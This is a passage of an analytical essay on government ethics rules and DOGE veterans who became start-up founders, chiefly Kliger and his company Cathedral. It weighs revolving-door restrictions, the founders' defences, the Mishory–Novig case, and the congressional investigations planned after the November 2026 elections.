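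Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project told the *Post* that fundraising would probably fall into a grey area under the 2020 instruction. This seems right, although fundraising seems closer to allowed than forbidden. Asking a private investor for money is not lobbying. It could count as preparation for lobbying only if the pitch was part of a plan to lobby particular officials, and an outsider couldn't tell without seeing the pitch.

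Hauser argues more broadly that the ethics rules were not designed for DOGE's short-term staff. Kliger's year of short assignments supports this, since even listing the places he may not contact takes some effort. The restrictions also last equally long whether an official served for eight weeks or eight years.

Norm Eisen, a former ethics lawyer in Barack Obama's White House, objects to the scale of the money. He told the *Post* that the founders appeared to have found "a new way to monetize government service" that went far beyond what lobbyists had dreamed of.

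His comparison with lobbyists points to a gap in the law. Sections 207 and 1045 mostly restrict talking to officials, because lobbyists are paid to do that. A founder makes money when his shares rise, which can happen long before he talks to anyone in government, because investors expect him to have access. Kliger could therefore have obeyed every rule and still profited from having been chief data officer.

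In the founders' defence, a person familiar with their pitches to investors told the *Post* that they had done everything "fairly, cleanly, openly, transparently". The source was anonymous and was describing the founders in general, so this is weak evidence about Kliger. The same person added that they had assumed anyone could become a target for congressional ethics investigators, which makes the openness sound like a precaution. Cathedral has not been especially open. Its spokesperson declined to comment when Jeans asked about the funding round, and the details came from unnamed sources. Start-ups often keep such details private, but doing so weakens a claim to transparency.

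A better defence is that the government needs people who understand new technology, and few of them will come if they have to give up their careers afterwards. The Pentagon's AI office depends on recruits from technology companies. Stanley came from Amazon Web Services, and Davey Gibian and Robert Malpass, two of his deputies in September, had worked at Palantir, which built Maven. Someone who has seen how badly the Pentagon's systems fit together may also build a more useful product.

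This works better for someone who spent several years learning those problems than for someone who held the post for less than two months. It also doesn't explain why a founder should be able to approach his former office so soon. A one-year ban on contact with the whole department, regardless of pay, would have left Kliger free to start Cathedral and hire whomever he liked, and would have spared him the suspicion that he was selling his contacts.

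The case of Elie Mishory, another DOGE veteran, looks more troubling. He had worked at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and became chief regulatory officer of Novig, a sports prediction market that needed the commission's approval. The approval was reportedly "among the fastest in CFTC history". A good application may explain the speed, but the link between Mishory's old job and his new employer is much more direct than anything yet published about Kliger.

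### Congress after the November elections

Two people told the *Post* that investors had already advised some founders to avoid any appearance of impropriety in case Democrats won control of Congress in November. In October, Raw Story's *Trump's 'original sin' in crosshairs of looming Congressional investigation list* (2026) reported that several groups of House Democrats planned to investigate Musk, including his time leading DOGE.

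Democrats then won both the House and the Senate. Within days, Orr Bueno (2026) predicted in *The DOGE Reckoning* that Congress would put Musk's "government takeover on trial". Robert Garcia will chair the House Oversight Committee, and Richard Blumenthal the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Bardella (2026) writes in *THE REPORT* that Democrats have begun sending letters with January deadlines.

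The White House counsel, Will Scharf, warned Garcia in a letter that the promised subpoenas "may cross the line into blatant criminality". Two days earlier, Trump had ordered the Justice Department to investigate Democrats for "threatening" his allies. Garcia replied that Congress gets its authority from the Constitution, "not from the permission of the White House". Todd Blanche, the attorney general, said that members of Garcia's committee should be "very worried", but softened his threats within days.

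No congressional inquiry appears to have named Kliger or Cathedral by early December. Democrats do not take control of the committees until January, so they cannot yet issue subpoenas on their own. Kliger is easier for them to investigate than most former DOGE staff, because his company already has federal contracts and a committee can request those from the agencies without his cooperation.
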